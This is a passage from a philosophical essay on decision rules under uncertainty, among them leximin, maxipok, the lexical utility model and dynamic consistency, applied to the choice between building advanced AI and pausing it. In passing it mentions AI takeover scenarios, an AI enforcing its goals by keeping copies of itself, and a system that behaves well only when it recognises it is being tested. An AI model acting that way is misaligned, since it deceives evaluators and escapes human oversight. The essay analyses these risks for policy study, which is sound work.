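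Decisive and accumulative catastrophes have different near misses. If an AI system tries to seize power and fails, many people may die, but their institutions survive and everyone knows what happened. Vredenburgh finds it plausible that, when the risk is decisive, a serious accident could lead to a ban. The second-worst outcome of building might then be a damaged world in which people decide to pause. If the risk accumulates, the near miss is a world that has become fragile but has not yet suffered the shock that would make it collapse. Perhaps nobody has died, and people have had no warning that would make them change course.

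The failed takeover is probably the worse near miss for people now alive because of the deaths, but the fragile world could be worse in terms of lost potential if people can no longer reverse its dependence on AI. A chooser has to decide which kind of catastrophe to consider before identifying Build's second-worst outcome, and both kinds may belong on the list.

As with building, the second-worst outcome of pausing could be sudden or gradual. A war over enforcement would be sudden, and the survivors might abandon or redesign the agreement that caused it. Permanent stagnation could result from repeated extensions of the pause, each of which seemed reasonable when the authorities approved it.

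Vredenburgh's argument also weakens the assumption that a pause prevents disempowerment. She is replying to Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, who describe ways humanity might survive AI. One is a technical plateau, at which AI stops becoming more capable. Vredenburgh objects that risks from widespread use could continue to accumulate after a plateau. A pause on development is a deliberate plateau, so it too may need limits on the use of existing systems. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would mostly allow those systems to continue.

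She would also count a world of very low average wellbeing as bad as extinction, even if everyone in it survived. In the table with state L, that would lower Build's score from 1 to 0 where AI treats people badly, and leximin would still choose Pause. But a halt under a sufficiently brutal regime would also score 0. Pause would then score 0 in every state, and leximin would choose Build.

Following the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Vredenburgh points out that what a precautionary principle permits can depend on whether it is applied to a single choice or a series of them. Deploying one more AI system adds very little risk, so a principle that applies only above some risk threshold would permit it. The same principle might forbid the whole series of deployments. It therefore can't guide the decision until someone picks which scope to use.

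Leximin has no such threshold, but an option's scope affects which outcomes it can have. If Build means releasing one more system, gradual disempowerment may not be a possible outcome, because no single release could cause it. If Build means decades of development, gradual disempowerment is one of the main candidates for second-worst outcome. Likewise, permanent stagnation could result from a policy of pausing until nobody objects to restarting, but not from a single six-month pause.

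### When both lists begin the same way

Even a chooser who settles on one standard and one scope faces a difficulty, because both options can lead to many degrees of near-extinction, all worse than the outcomes described so far. A pandemic might kill everyone, all but a few thousand people, 99.999 percent of people, or 99.99 percent. It could follow Build if somebody misused AI, or follow Pause if a pathogen emerged that AI might have stopped.

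Suppose a chooser ranks these outcomes by the number of survivors and finds the same ones on both sides.

| Position | Build | Pause |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 |
| Second-worst | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Third-worst | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Fourth-worst | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Fifth-worst | 80 million | 80 million |

The first five pairs of outcomes are tied under leximin, and the comparison has not yet reached loss of control, stagnation or repression. The next outcome listed for only one option will break the tie. If somebody thinks of a plague that would leave 2 million survivors during a pause but that advanced AI would prevent, Pause's fifth-worst outcome becomes 2 million survivors while Build's remains 80 million, so Build wins. Pause wins if they think instead of a disaster that would leave 2 million survivors only after Build. Counting survivors more precisely would break the tie sooner,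 but the choice could then depend on a difference as small as 5,000 survivors against 5,001.

People disagree about whether AI would produce intermediate outcomes like these. Redwood Research's estimates include many worlds in which a takeover kills a large share of people and spares the rest. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin instead expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that any survivors might still be killed later, because once people had permanently lost control, an AI system would have billions of years in which to kill them.

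All of this is guesswork about systems that don't exist, but the run of ties would remain even if Levin is right. Levin claims only that intermediate outcomes of an AI takeover are unlikely, and low probability makes no difference to leximin unless the chooser leaves those outcomes off the list as not credible. And plagues and nuclear wars could still leave any number of survivors under either option.

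The set-based version of leximin doesn't count states, so adding plagues with the same number of survivors doesn't change its ranking. But if building and pausing can each produce every level from 0 to 5, both have the set {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} and the rule ranks them equally, which is a worse problem than counting states. Because a pause can fail in secret, it can lead to loss of control, to rule by a small group and even to AI that its makers manage to control. Building can lead to war, plague and repression, and also to stagnation, since whoever gets superintelligence first might forbid all further research.

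Removing one outcome from one set breaks the tie, but the result isn't always sensible. Suppose Build can't lead to level 3, an ordinary life without advanced AI, and Pause can lead to all six levels. If we add 1 to every score and put a zero at the end of the shorter list, Build's list is 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 0 and Pause's is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. Build wins at the fourth position, by 5 to 4. Pause loses because it has an extra possible outcome that most people would find tolerable.

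Ordinary leximin can still separate two options with the same set of outcomes, because it counts how many states lead to each outcome. The verdict then depends again on how finely the chooser has divided the plagues, wars and AI failures into states. If both options can lead to every outcome, most people would want to know how likely each option is to lead to extinction, and neither version of leximin takes that into account.

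## Breaking the tie by the probability of catastrophe

A chooser who knows that Build and Pause could both end in extinction can still pick the one that makes extinction less likely. Bostrom recommends a rule of this kind, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

Maxipok can't rank the options in the running table without probabilities. Suppose U has a probability of 0.2, O has 0.01 and N has the remaining 0.79. For now, only extinction counts as an existential catastrophe.

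| | State that ends in extinction | Probability of extinction | Probability of an OK outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Build** | U | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Pause** | O | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Maxipok chooses Pause. Leximin still chooses Build, because the two extinctions tie and it then compares 4 with 3. It would do so even if U were almost certain and O had a one-in-a-billion chance. Maxipok, in turn, ignores the differences between 3, 4 and 5, so it would still choose Pause if the 5 became 5 million.

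Dividing a state does not change maxipok's verdict. When the chooser splits U into takeover and misuse, leximin switches from Build to Pause, but maxipok adds the probabilities of the two parts, say 0.15 and 0.05, and gets the same 0.2. The safety researcher and the virologist can each list ten versions of the danger they know best without changing maxipok's verdict, as long as they agree on the total probability of each danger.

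This tie-break requires someone to estimate each option's total probability of catastrophe. Bostrom uses "probability" to mean roughly the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the evidence available now, so the estimate doesn't require statistics. An empty cave is unsafe in this sense if nobody can tell whether a hungry lion lives there. But the chooser turned to leximin because they doubted that the evidence supported any particular degree of belief about U and O.

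### A rule of thumb

Bostrom bases maxipok on an argument about expected value. His most conservative estimate is that extinction would mean the loss of 10^16 lives, and he calculates from this that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. He concludes that lowering existential risk should be a dominant consideration for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind.

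Bostrom nevertheless calls maxipok a rule of thumb "at best", because people have other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe. He offers it to help altruists set priorities, since they have too little money and time to spread over every good cause. So he does not give the probability of catastrophe lexical priority. He weighs the loss from existential catastrophe against other losses and finds it enormous, which leaves room for exceptions.

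Existential catastrophe includes permanent stagnation as well as extinction, so the rule can favour Build over Pause. Suppose that, if the outside danger doesn't strike, there is a probability q that the pause never ends and humanity stagnates for good. Pause then leads to existential catastrophe with probability 0.01 + 0.99q, which exceeds Build's 0.2 once q is above about 0.19. Someone who minimises only the probability of extinction would still choose Pause. Build's probability of existential catastrophe would also rise if AI might leave people alive but permanently powerless, so anyone using maxipok has to estimate these risks as well as the two in the table.

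### Kavka on nuclear deterrence

The philosopher Gregory Kavka made an earlier argument of this kind in 1980, during the Cold War, about whether a superpower should keep nuclear weapons to deter its rival. Keeping them risked nuclear war, and giving them up risked domination by the rival. Kavka thought that nuclear war would be the worse disaster, but that giving up the weapons was more likely to lead to domination than keeping them was to lead to war.

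Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle, which McMahan quotes in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, applies when the chooser has no reliable numbers for the probabilities or values of the outcomes but is confident about their order. Kavka held that it is then rational to choose the option that minimises the probability of disaster. He concluded that the US should keep its deterrent, even though this policy carried a higher risk of the worse disaster.

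McMahan replied that a ranking of probabilities may not show which policy is safer, because each policy could lead to either disaster. Deterrence might fail to prevent Soviet domination, and disarmament would not rule out nuclear war. If we assume that the two disasters would not both occur, the total risk of a policy is the sum of their probabilities under that policy.

| | First set | Second set |
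|---|---|---|
| War under deterrence | 5% | 5% |
| Domination under deterrence | 3% | 3% |
| War under disarmament | 1% | 1% |
| Domination under disarmament | 6% | 10% |
| **Total under deterrence** | 8% | 8% |
| **Total under disarmament** | 7% | 11% |

In both sets, domination under disarmament is the most likely of the four events, followed by war under deterrence, domination under deterrence and war under disarmament. But disarmament is safer in the first set, and deterrence is safer in the second.

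Kavka therefore also had to assume that war under disarmament was at least as likely as domination under deterrence. McMahan thought this might well be false. The Soviet Union would have no defensive reason to attack a disarmed US, and supporters of deterrence had themselves warned that small weaknesses in the American arsenal could let the Soviets coerce a surrender.

McMahan also defended a rival principle that takes account of how bad each disaster is. It favours making a very bad outcome less likely, even if a significantly less bad one becomes more likely, provided that the increase in probability is not much larger than the decrease and no other bad effects outweigh the gain. On this principle, he preferred disarmament with strong conventional forces to the existing policy of deterrence, mainly because nuclear war could prevent future generations from existing.

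Kavka's two disasters were unequal, so following his principle meant ignoring a recognised difference in severity. In the running table both disasters score 0, so there is no difference to ignore. Minimising the probability of disaster is therefore more plausible here than it was for nuclear weapons. McMahan's rival principle cannot be used to choose between Build and Pause, because neither extinction is worse.

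His point about adding probabilities still matters when each option has two routes to extinction, instead of the one shown in the table. During a real pause, a secret project might build uncontrollable AI, and after a decision to build, AI might fail to avert the outside danger. Even someone sure that AI is more likely to kill everyone under Build than a plague is under Pause could not conclude that pausing is safer. They would also have to compare the risk from secret AI during the pause with the risk that AI fails to stop the plague.

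### The lexical utility model

Minimising the probability of catastrophe doesn't help to choose between two options that are equally likely to end in one. In 2021, the philosophers Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches added a second step for such cases in the lexical utility model, a formal version of the precautionary principle. Daniel Steel and Bartha extended the model in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* (2023).

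As Stefánsson sets out the basic version, every outcome receives two utilities. The first, u1, is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The second, u2, measures ordinary costs and benefits. The chooser then calculates two expected utilities for each option A by adding up over the states s:

EU1(A) = sum of p(s | A) × u1(A, s)

EU2(A) = sum of p(s | A) × u2(A, s)

Here p(s | A) is the probability of state s if the chooser takes option A. Option B is better than A if EU1(B) is higher than EU1(A), or if they are equal and EU2(B) is higher than EU2(A). Since u1 is −1 in a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, EU1 is the negative of the probability of catastrophe.

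An example needs a third option, such as Cap, a policy that allows AI development only up to a fixed limit. The table below uses the probabilities already given for the three states and treats the scores as amounts when computing u2.

| | U (0.2) | O (0.01) | N (0.79) | EU1 | EU2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 0 | 4 | 5 | −0.2 | 3.99 |
| **Pause** | 3 | 0 | 3 | −0.01 | 2.97 |
| **Cap** | 2 | 0 | 4 | −0.01 | 3.56 |

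Build has the highest ordinary expected utility but loses at the first comparison, because it makes extinction 20 times as likely as Pause or Cap does. Pause and Cap tie at that comparison, and Cap wins the second by 3.56 to 2.97, so the full order is Cap, Pause, Build. Leximin gives the reverse order, because the second-worst outcomes are 4 for Build, 3 for Pause and 2 for Cap.

The second comparison matters only when the probabilities of catastrophe are exactly equal. If Cap made extinction more likely by one part in ten million, Pause would win, however much more good Cap did in N. This feature of the model is the target of Stefánsson's trilemma about tiny differences, cycles and paralysis.

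Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023), in *Reasonable precaution or unjust discrimination?*, explain why the model appeals to defenders of precaution. It gives up only one assumption of standard decision theory, the form of continuity which implies that, for any three outcomes, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If no outcome is catastrophic, every first utility is 0 and the chooser maximises expected utility. Precaution then needs no special principle, because it follows from the usual rule once someone has judged that some outcomes are catastrophes.

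Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne extend the model to choices that may involve moral catastrophes as well as physical ones. One of their cases is blood donation. Tests cannot detect HIV in donated blood for about ten days after infection, and health authorities have long excluded men who have sex with men as a precaution, which critics consider discriminatory. In the extended model, people can rank such discrimination above infection, below it or on the same level, where the two can be traded off against each other.

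The same extension suits a chooser who regards permanent repression as a separate catastrophe. They could compare the risk of extinction first, then the risk of repression, and then ordinary benefits. They would then prefer a pause without a surveillance state to one that required it if both carried the same risk of extinction, but they would accept the surveillance state to avoid even a slightly higher risk of extinction. If they instead weighed both risks together at the top level, a large enough fall in the risk of repression could outweigh a slightly higher risk of extinction.

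DesRoches, Bartha and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Nudging, Catastrophes, and Cost Benefit Analysis*, apply the model to policies that steer people's behaviour to limit climate change. They argue that cost-benefit analysis works well for ordinary gains and losses but poorly when both climate change and the nudges meant to limit it might end in catastrophe.

### Dividing resources between catastrophes

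Critics have often called the precautionary principle irrational because it provides no way to divide resources among several possible catastrophes, or between catastrophes and lesser problems. *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle* responds with proofs of which division maximises lexical utility under different assumptions.

One of these assumptions is about whether a catastrophe leaves anything to protect afterwards. Stefánsson reports that Steel and Bartha's rule is to minimise the expected number of catastrophes when they are equally bad and can occur together. When a catastrophe is "terminal", meaning that nothing that happens afterwards makes any difference, the rule is to minimise its probability.

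The two rules can disagree about where to spend money. Take two independent dangers, AI with a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a plague with a 10 percent chance. One programme would lower the AI risk to 41 percent, and another would eliminate the plague risk. If society would survive either catastrophe, the expected number is 0.51 with the AI programme and 0.50 with the plague programme, so the plague programme is better. If either catastrophe would kill everyone, what matters is the chance of escaping both:

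- with the AI programme, 0.59 × 0.90 = 0.531;
- with the plague programme, 0.50 × 1 = 0.50.

The AI programme is now better, because half of the plague programme's effort is, in a sense, wasted on protecting people whom AI would have killed anyway.

Giving absolute priority to preventing catastrophe can still mean dividing money between dangers instead of spending it all on the largest. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 16 percent from AI and 4 percent from a plague, and each million dollars spent on a danger halves its risk. With four million dollars, the best division under either rule is three for AI and one for the plague, which leaves both risks at 2 percent. Spending all four on AI would leave its risk at 1 percent and the plague's at 4 percent.

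Steel and Bartha also explain how the model can recommend balancing disaster prevention against other concerns. This may be partly because the model gives priority to reducing the long-run risk of catastrophe. A society that ruined its economy to prevent this year's disasters would have less to spend on preventing later ones. Where extra spending no longer lowers the long-run risk at all, the second comparison decides, and the money can go to schools and hospitals. But as long as another dollar lowers that risk by any amount, the model requires spending it on prevention.

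### When the chooser has only a range

Few people would claim to know that the probability of U is exactly 0.2. A chooser might instead put it between 0.01 and 0.5, and the probability of O between 0.005 and 0.05. One cautious rule is to choose the option whose highest probability of catastrophe is lowest. That probability is 0.5 for Build and 0.05 for Pause, so the rule selects Pause. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne report that Bartha and DesRoches's model can also be extended to imprecise probabilities.

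With these ranges, a less cautious chooser would probably also prefer Pause, because it has the lower minimum (0.005 against 0.01) and the lower midpoint (0.0275 against 0.255). Magnus Vinding's measure of the degree of justification comes to about 0.85 in favour of Pause. But the ranges overlap, and if U is 0.01 and O is 0.05, Build is safer. Someone who requires one option to be safer under every admissible pair of probabilities will therefore still have no preference.

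The cautious rule applies maximin to probabilities of extinction instead of outcomes, so it too considers only the worst case. If the ranges were 0.01 to 0.06 for U and 0.04 to 0.05 for O, the rule would still select Pause, because 0.05 is less than 0.06, even though most of U's range lies below all of O's. The upper limit of a range is usually its least well-supported figure, and a single pessimistic expert can raise it. If the chooser doesn't exclude any probability, both ranges run from 0 to 1 and the options tie, as they did when maximin was applied to outcomes.

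Bostrom gives a reason not to set upper limits too low. When a scientific analysis finds that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, the chance of a serious mistake in the analysis may be much larger than the probability it gives. Suppose astronomers calculate a one-in-a-million chance that an asteroid kills everyone this century, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have made a serious error. If the true risk would be 1 percent in that case, the overall risk is about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible error.

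Ranges also bring back a mild form of the problem with dividing states. A chooser might think that takeover has a probability of at most 0.4 and misuse at most 0.3, but that the probability of either one happening is at most 0.5, because the two probabilities could not both be at their highest. Adding the two limits would give 0.7 and make Build look worse than it did before U was divided. To keep the verdict from depending on how U is divided, the chooser has to set a limit on U as a whole.

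### Knowing only which danger is likelier

Some people would not give even a range but would say that U is more likely than O. That is enough to break the tie in the running table, because each option leads to extinction in exactly one of these two states. Pause is therefore the safer option, however much more likely U is.

Ranking the probabilities is no longer enough when the chooser ranks the parts of U separately. Suppose they think the outside danger is more likely than takeover, and takeover is more likely than misuse. If the probabilities are 5, 4 and 3 percent, Build has a 7 percent risk of catastrophe, from takeover or misuse, and Pause has a 5 percent risk, from the outside danger. If they are 5, 2 and 1 percent, Build's risk falls to 3 percent and Pause's stays at 5. The ranking is the same in both cases, so the chooser can't tell from it which option to prefer. This is another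 form of McMahan's objection to Kavka.

Alcalde-Unzu, Arlegi and Ballester (2012) study choosers with still less information in *Uncertainty with ordinal likelihood information*. They describe each option by a list of its possible outcomes, from most to least likely, and assume that the chooser can't compare likelihoods across options. With the probabilities above, Build's list is 5, 0, 4 and Pause's is 3, 0. Extinction comes second on both lists, although it is 20 times as likely under Build. A chooser with only these lists can't minimise the probability of extinction.

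They can't satisfy every reasonable-looking condition on such lists either. Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues consider three:

- exchanging two outcomes so that the better one becomes more likely improves an option;
- adding a least likely outcome improves an option if it is better than everything on the list, and makes the option worse if it is worse than everything;
- if one list is better than a second, and a third is better than a fourth, then the first followed by the third is at least as good as the second followed by the fourth, provided that neither combined list repeats an outcome.

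The outcomes 0, 3 and 5 show that the conditions conflict. The second condition makes (0, 3) better than (0), and (5) better than (5, 3). The third then makes (0, 3, 5) at least as good as (0, 5, 3). But the first condition makes (0, 5, 3) better, because its 5 is likelier than its 3.

Alcalde-Unzu and colleagues blame the third condition because it ignores the length of the lists, although a new outcome probably matters less at the end of a long list than at the end of a short one. They replace it and derive several families of rules. One resembles leximin but takes account of likelihoods. Another focuses on each option's most likely outcome, which would favour Build by 5 to 3 and ignore a 20 percent risk of extinction. A third takes a weighted average of the outcomes' values, with larger weights for likelier ones.

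An earlier approach by the economist David Kelsey ranks the states by likelihood instead of ranking each option's outcomes, so it keeps the comparison between U and O. Stewart notes the view that, under severe uncertainty, decision makers may be unable or unwilling to make definite comparisons of likelihood. None of these probabilistic tie-breakers can help such decision makers.

### What estimates of the risk would have to show

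The figures of 0.2 and 0.01 are illustrations. Choosing between Build and Pause requires a probability of catastrophe for each, and published estimates of existential risk are difficult to convert into that form. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for this century were fairly typical among people who had examined the question. He added that these estimates relied heavily on subjective judgement and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

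That range is more than a decade old and combines every danger into one total. Someone who starts from 15 percent might assign ten percentage points to AI and five to everything else, or the reverse, and applying maxipok could then lead to opposite choices. The total also doesn't show how the risk would change if people built AI faster or stopped. Comparing the options requires the probability of catastrophe given each one.

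The evidence about natural dangers is firmer. Humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years, and the record of asteroid impacts and scientific models of supervolcanoes and similar threats imply that they are extremely unlikely to cause extinction within a century. Bostrom therefore expected most of the risk to come from new technologies, which people have no record of surviving. If O covers only asteroids and volcanoes, its probability should be very low. If it includes engineered plagues, humanity's long survival is much less reassuring, and estimating the gap between U and O requires judgement about both probabilities.

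Estimates can also differ because they count different outcomes as catastrophes. Suppose someone gives AI takeover a probability of 20 percent and accepts Ryan Greenblatt's guess that about a quarter of takeovers would cause extinction, which makes their probability of extinction by AI 5 percent. If they also think an outside danger has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone during a pause, minimising the risk of extinction favours Build, but maxipok favours Pause if the survivors of a takeover would have lost nearly all of humanity's potential.

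### MacAskill and Assadi against maxipok

Even if the estimates are reliable, lowering the probability of catastrophe might not be the best aim. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi imagine a future in which small terrorist groups can make bioweapons capable of killing everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to 0, but it would lock in more authoritarian control and less diversity, making all future civilisation 5 percent less valuable. Under maxipok, the world government is the better choice, but it has the lower expected value (0.95 with it and 0.99 without it, if a surviving civilisation is otherwise worth 1).

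MacAskill and Assadi divide the effect of an action x into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it, and let b stand for a baseline in which the chooser does nothing useful. Then

overall impact = (Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb)

The first part is the action's existential impact, and the second is its trajectory impact. For the world government, these are 0.01 and −0.05, for a total of −0.04. Under Maxipok, only the existential impact matters.

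Ignoring the second part would do little harm if trajectory impacts were always small. They would be small if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to some very high value, an assumption that MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Bostrom thought the idea of existential risk becomes more useful the more cleanly the likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones. He suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time.

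MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. An immortal dictator might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or avoid learning it so as not to change. They also consider a second defence, that value has an upper limit which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, replies that badness probably has no lower limit, so there would be a long tail of terrible futures instead of two clusters. A third defence is that the best uses of resources are so much better than all others that a future without them is comparatively worthless. But different groups may control different star systems and use them in different ways, so the total value could lie anywhere between these extremes. Anyone unsure whether Dichotomy is true should also give some weight to futures in the middle.

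The coming century could fix some values or institutions more or less permanently, and Forethought considers this at least as likely as extinction. An advanced AI system could enforce a constitution indefinitely by keeping copies of itself and checking that its goals had not changed. A defender who accepts that trajectories matter therefore can't assume that their effects will fade over millions of years.

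Using maxipok only to break ties does little to avoid this objection. Maximin and leximin rank options first by their worst outcomes, and extinction is possible whatever people do. If we count every extinction as equally bad, the worst outcomes nearly always tie, so the tie-breaker decides nearly every choice. It would still select the world government. If bioweapons were the only way to go extinct, maximin would select the world government without a tie-breaker.

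The lexical utility model is only slightly better protected. Its second comparison would count the 5 percent loss of value, but the chooser never reaches that comparison because the options already differ by one percentage point in the first.

The objection also applies to Build and Pause. If we treat the scores as amounts and take Pause as the baseline, Build's existential impact is −0.57, because it lowers the chance of survival from 0.99 to 0.8. Its trajectory impact is about 1.59, because the futures in which people survive are better with AI than without it. Build's expected value is therefore 1.02 higher than Pause's, but maxipok still selects Pause.

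This result depends on a scale that places life without AI only three-fifths of the way from extinction to the best future in the table. If surviving with AI is worth 1 and surviving without it is worth v, Pause has the higher expected value whenever v is above about 0.81 (0.99v > 0.8). Many people would probably put v higher than that when judging by ordinary welfare. Someone who thinks that advanced AI would let humanity settle the galaxy might put v close to 0, but permanently forgoing such a future would then be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, and would count against Pause under maxipok. The objection is strongest for values in between, where a pause gives up a lot of value but not enough to count as a catastrophe.

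But trajectory impacts need not favour building. MacAskill and Assadi list international agreements on AI regulation or limits on computing power among the ways to give humanity more time to deliberate before making permanent decisions. They also warn against locking in authoritarian institutions, which a badly designed pause might do.

A reader commenting on Forethought's summary makes a more basic objection, that maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk. With AI, the reader writes, they may not know whether to slow development or to press on and try to solve alignment before someone less careful builds a dangerous system. Maxipok still gives people in that position the right criterion, but they need the probability of catastrophe under Build and under Pause to choose between them.

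## Pausing, learning and resuming: does leximin keep to its plans?

People who call for a pause in AI development usually want to use it to find out whether anyone could control advanced AI, and to resume development if so. Each of their options is therefore a plan that specifies a first step and what to do next depending on what the chooser learns.

Suppose people pause, test the AI, and resume if it passes. In U the AI fails and the pause continues, which scores 3. In O the outside danger strikes before the testing ends, and everyone dies. In N the AI passes and people build it, but the delay makes the outcome worse, so it scores 4 instead of 5.

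| | U | O | N | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Build** | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0, 4, 5 |
| **Pause** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0, 3, 3 |
| **Pause, test, resume if the AI passes** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0, 3, 4 |

The testing plan dominates Pause, but leximin still ranks Build first, by 4 to 3 at the second position. If the chooser divides U into takeover and misuse, Build's list becomes 0, 0, 4, 5 and the testing plan's becomes 0, 3, 3, 4, so leximin ranks the testing plan first. People may divide U this way when they are already halfway through carrying out a plan.

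### Four ways to use a test

After pausing, people must decide whether to resume if the AI fails the test and whether to resume if it passes, so there are four possible plans.

| Plan after pausing | U | O | N | Worst | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Resume if the AI passes** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0, 3, 4 |
| **Never resume** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0, 3, 3 |
| **Resume whatever the result** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0, 0, 4 |
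| **Resume only if the AI fails** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0, 0, 3 |

Maximin ranks all four plans equally, including the absurd last one. This is the drowning effect again. After people have paused, nothing they do with the test can prevent extinction in O, so all four plans have the same worst case, and maximin ignores any difference the test could make. Leximin ranks the plans in the order shown.

Maximin's indifference ends if the outside danger does not strike and the AI fails its test. Holding back then scores 3, while resuming, which is part of the last plan, scores 0. A chooser who followed maximin and had picked that plan at the outset would have to abandon it.

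Decision theorists discuss such cases in terms of dynamic consistency, which means that a plan judged best at the start is still judged best later. Fargier and Guillaume (2018), in *Sequential decision making under uncertainty*, define it for decision trees without probabilities. Some branching points in a decision tree are choices, and others are events outside the chooser's control. A best plan is dynamically consistent if, at every choice it could lead to, the rest of the plan is still best among the options available there. They call a rule compatible with dynamic consistency if, in every tree, at least one of the rule's best plans has this property.

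Maximin meets this rather lenient requirement, and we can find a plan that qualifies by working backwards through the tree. At the last choices, maximin has us hold back after a failed test and resume after a passed one, which gives the sensible testing plan. But this doesn't help with the first choice, because building and pausing both still have a worst outcome of 0, and there is no earlier choice to separate them.

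Hurwicz's rule, which takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes, fails even the lenient test. In Fargier and Guillaume's example, the best outcome has a weight of 0.9. The best plan at the start includes going "up" at a later choice, because this raises the plan's worst outcome from 0 to 0.04 while its best outcome, on another branch, stays at 1. When the chooser reaches that later choice, the other branch is no longer available, and "down" scores 0.864 while "up" scores 0.684. The chooser could decide in advance to stick to the plan, a policy called resolute choice. Many theorists reject it because they think a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

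### Why leximin is consistent on a fixed list

For maximin, Fargier and Guillaume rely on weak monotonicity, which means that if one set of prospects is at least as good as another, it remains so after the same prospects are added to both. Leximin satisfies a stronger version, in which a strict preference also stays strict. This stronger version is the separability condition applied to branches of a tree.

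Leximin ranks two plans by the lowest score that occurs more often in one than in the other. Adding the same outcomes to both plans raises their counts equally, so that score and the ranking stay the same. Extinction in O adds one 0 to each of the four plans. If the chooser learns that O will not happen and removes it, the plans keep their order, from best to worst: (3, 4), (3, 3), (0, 4), (0, 3).

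Learning can still change the ranking of Build and the testing plan. Once O is ruled out, Build scores 0 and 5 and the testing plan scores 3 and 4, so the testing plan moves ahead. This is consistent, because the two options differ in O and Build led only because it scores 4 in O. If the chooser could find out about O before acting, leximin would favour a fourth option from the start, which is to build if the outside danger is coming and otherwise pause and test. This option scores 3, 4 and 4, which ranks above every option in the first table.

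So leximin keeps to its plans as long as learning only removes states from the list. Research on AI also adds to the list.

### When the list changes

Suppose that in January a government uses the list U, O and N and decides to start building in a year. By June, AI researchers are treating takeover and misuse as separate dangers, and leximin recommends the testing plan instead. In October, virologists persuade the government to divide the outside danger into an engineered plague and an asteroid. Build's list is then 0, 0, 4, 4, 5 and the testing plan's is 0, 0, 3, 3, 4, so leximin recommends Build again.

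If each change of course means cancelling contracts and moving staff, the government pays for two changes and ends up back at its original policy, even though it followed leximin correctly each time.

A defender of leximin could deny that this is inconsistency in the strict sense. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, stresses that dynamic consistency concerns plans for the contingencies the chooser envisages. In January the government had not envisaged misuse as a separate contingency, so it had no plan for misuse that it could later break.

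This is a fair reply when people discover something wholly new. For example, testers might find that a system behaves well only when it recognises that it is being tested. If nobody had thought of that, any rule might give a new answer, including one that uses probabilities. But dividing a danger that was already on the list changes leximin's answer, though not that of maximin or of a rule that uses probabilities, even though the government has learned only that it can describe U in more detail.

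### Replacing a branch with one value

Large decision trees contain too many plans to compare one by one, so people often work backwards, replacing each branch with its certainty equivalent, the outcome that would be exactly as good as the branch if it were certain. In *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief*, Giang (2012) asks which rules for complete ignorance give the same answer by this method as when applied to the whole tree, a property Giang calls sequential consistency.

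Hurwicz's rule fails again. Say an option could score 0 or 5, and the chooser values it at the average, 2.5. If the chooser will first get news that either establishes the 0 or leaves both scores possible, the second branch is worth 2.5. Working backwards, the option is then worth the average of 0 and 2.5, which is 1.25, half its earlier value even though the option itself hasn't changed.

Giang considers rules under which only the best and worst outcomes count, a certain outcome is worth its own score, improvements never lower a value, and values change continuously. Sequential consistency leaves only rules with a fixed level, a:

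- if every possible outcome is at or above a, the option is worth its worst outcome;
- if every possible outcome is at or below a, it is worth its best outcome;
- if there are outcomes on both sides, it is worth exactly a.

The value of *a* is at the bottom of the scale for maximin and at the top for maximax. On a scale from 0 to 5, Build, Pause and the testing plan all tie for any *a* up to 3, so only a fairly hopeful chooser, with *a* above 3, can rank one above another.

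Giang's theorem does not cover leximin, because leximin depends on middling outcomes and is not continuous. Build, whose possible outcomes are 0, 4 and 5, has no certainty equivalent under leximin, because a certain 0 is worse than Build and any certain outcome above 0 is better.

A chooser who replaces a branch with its worst outcome can get the wrong answer. In the version of the running table where Pause scores 4.5 in U and N, leximin ranks Pause above Build. Now suppose the first news will be whether N holds, and the chooser replaces the branch containing U and O with its worst outcome, which is 0 for both options. That leaves Build with 0 and 5 and Pause with 0 and 4.5. Build now wins, because the substitution discards Build's 4 and one of Pause's 4.5s.

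The remedy is to carry the whole list of outcomes back through the tree, as Fargier and Guillaume do in their general procedure. This always finds a best plan because leximin is monotonic. It takes more bookkeeping, but that hardly matters for a tree as small as the one about AI.

### Degrees of possibility

Some computer scientists give the chooser slightly more information than a bare list of states. In possibility theory, each state has a degree from 0 (impossible) to 1 (entirely possible), and several states can have degree 1 at once. Fargier, Ben Amor and Guezguez (2012), in *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, study plans under several rules of this kind. The pessimistic rule gives an option the value

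max over u of min(u, 1 − possibility of scoring below u)

The rule rates an option highly if the option is nearly certain to reach a high score. Scores and possibilities must share a scale, so we divide the running table's scores by 5. We treat U and N as entirely possible and give O a possibility of 0.3.

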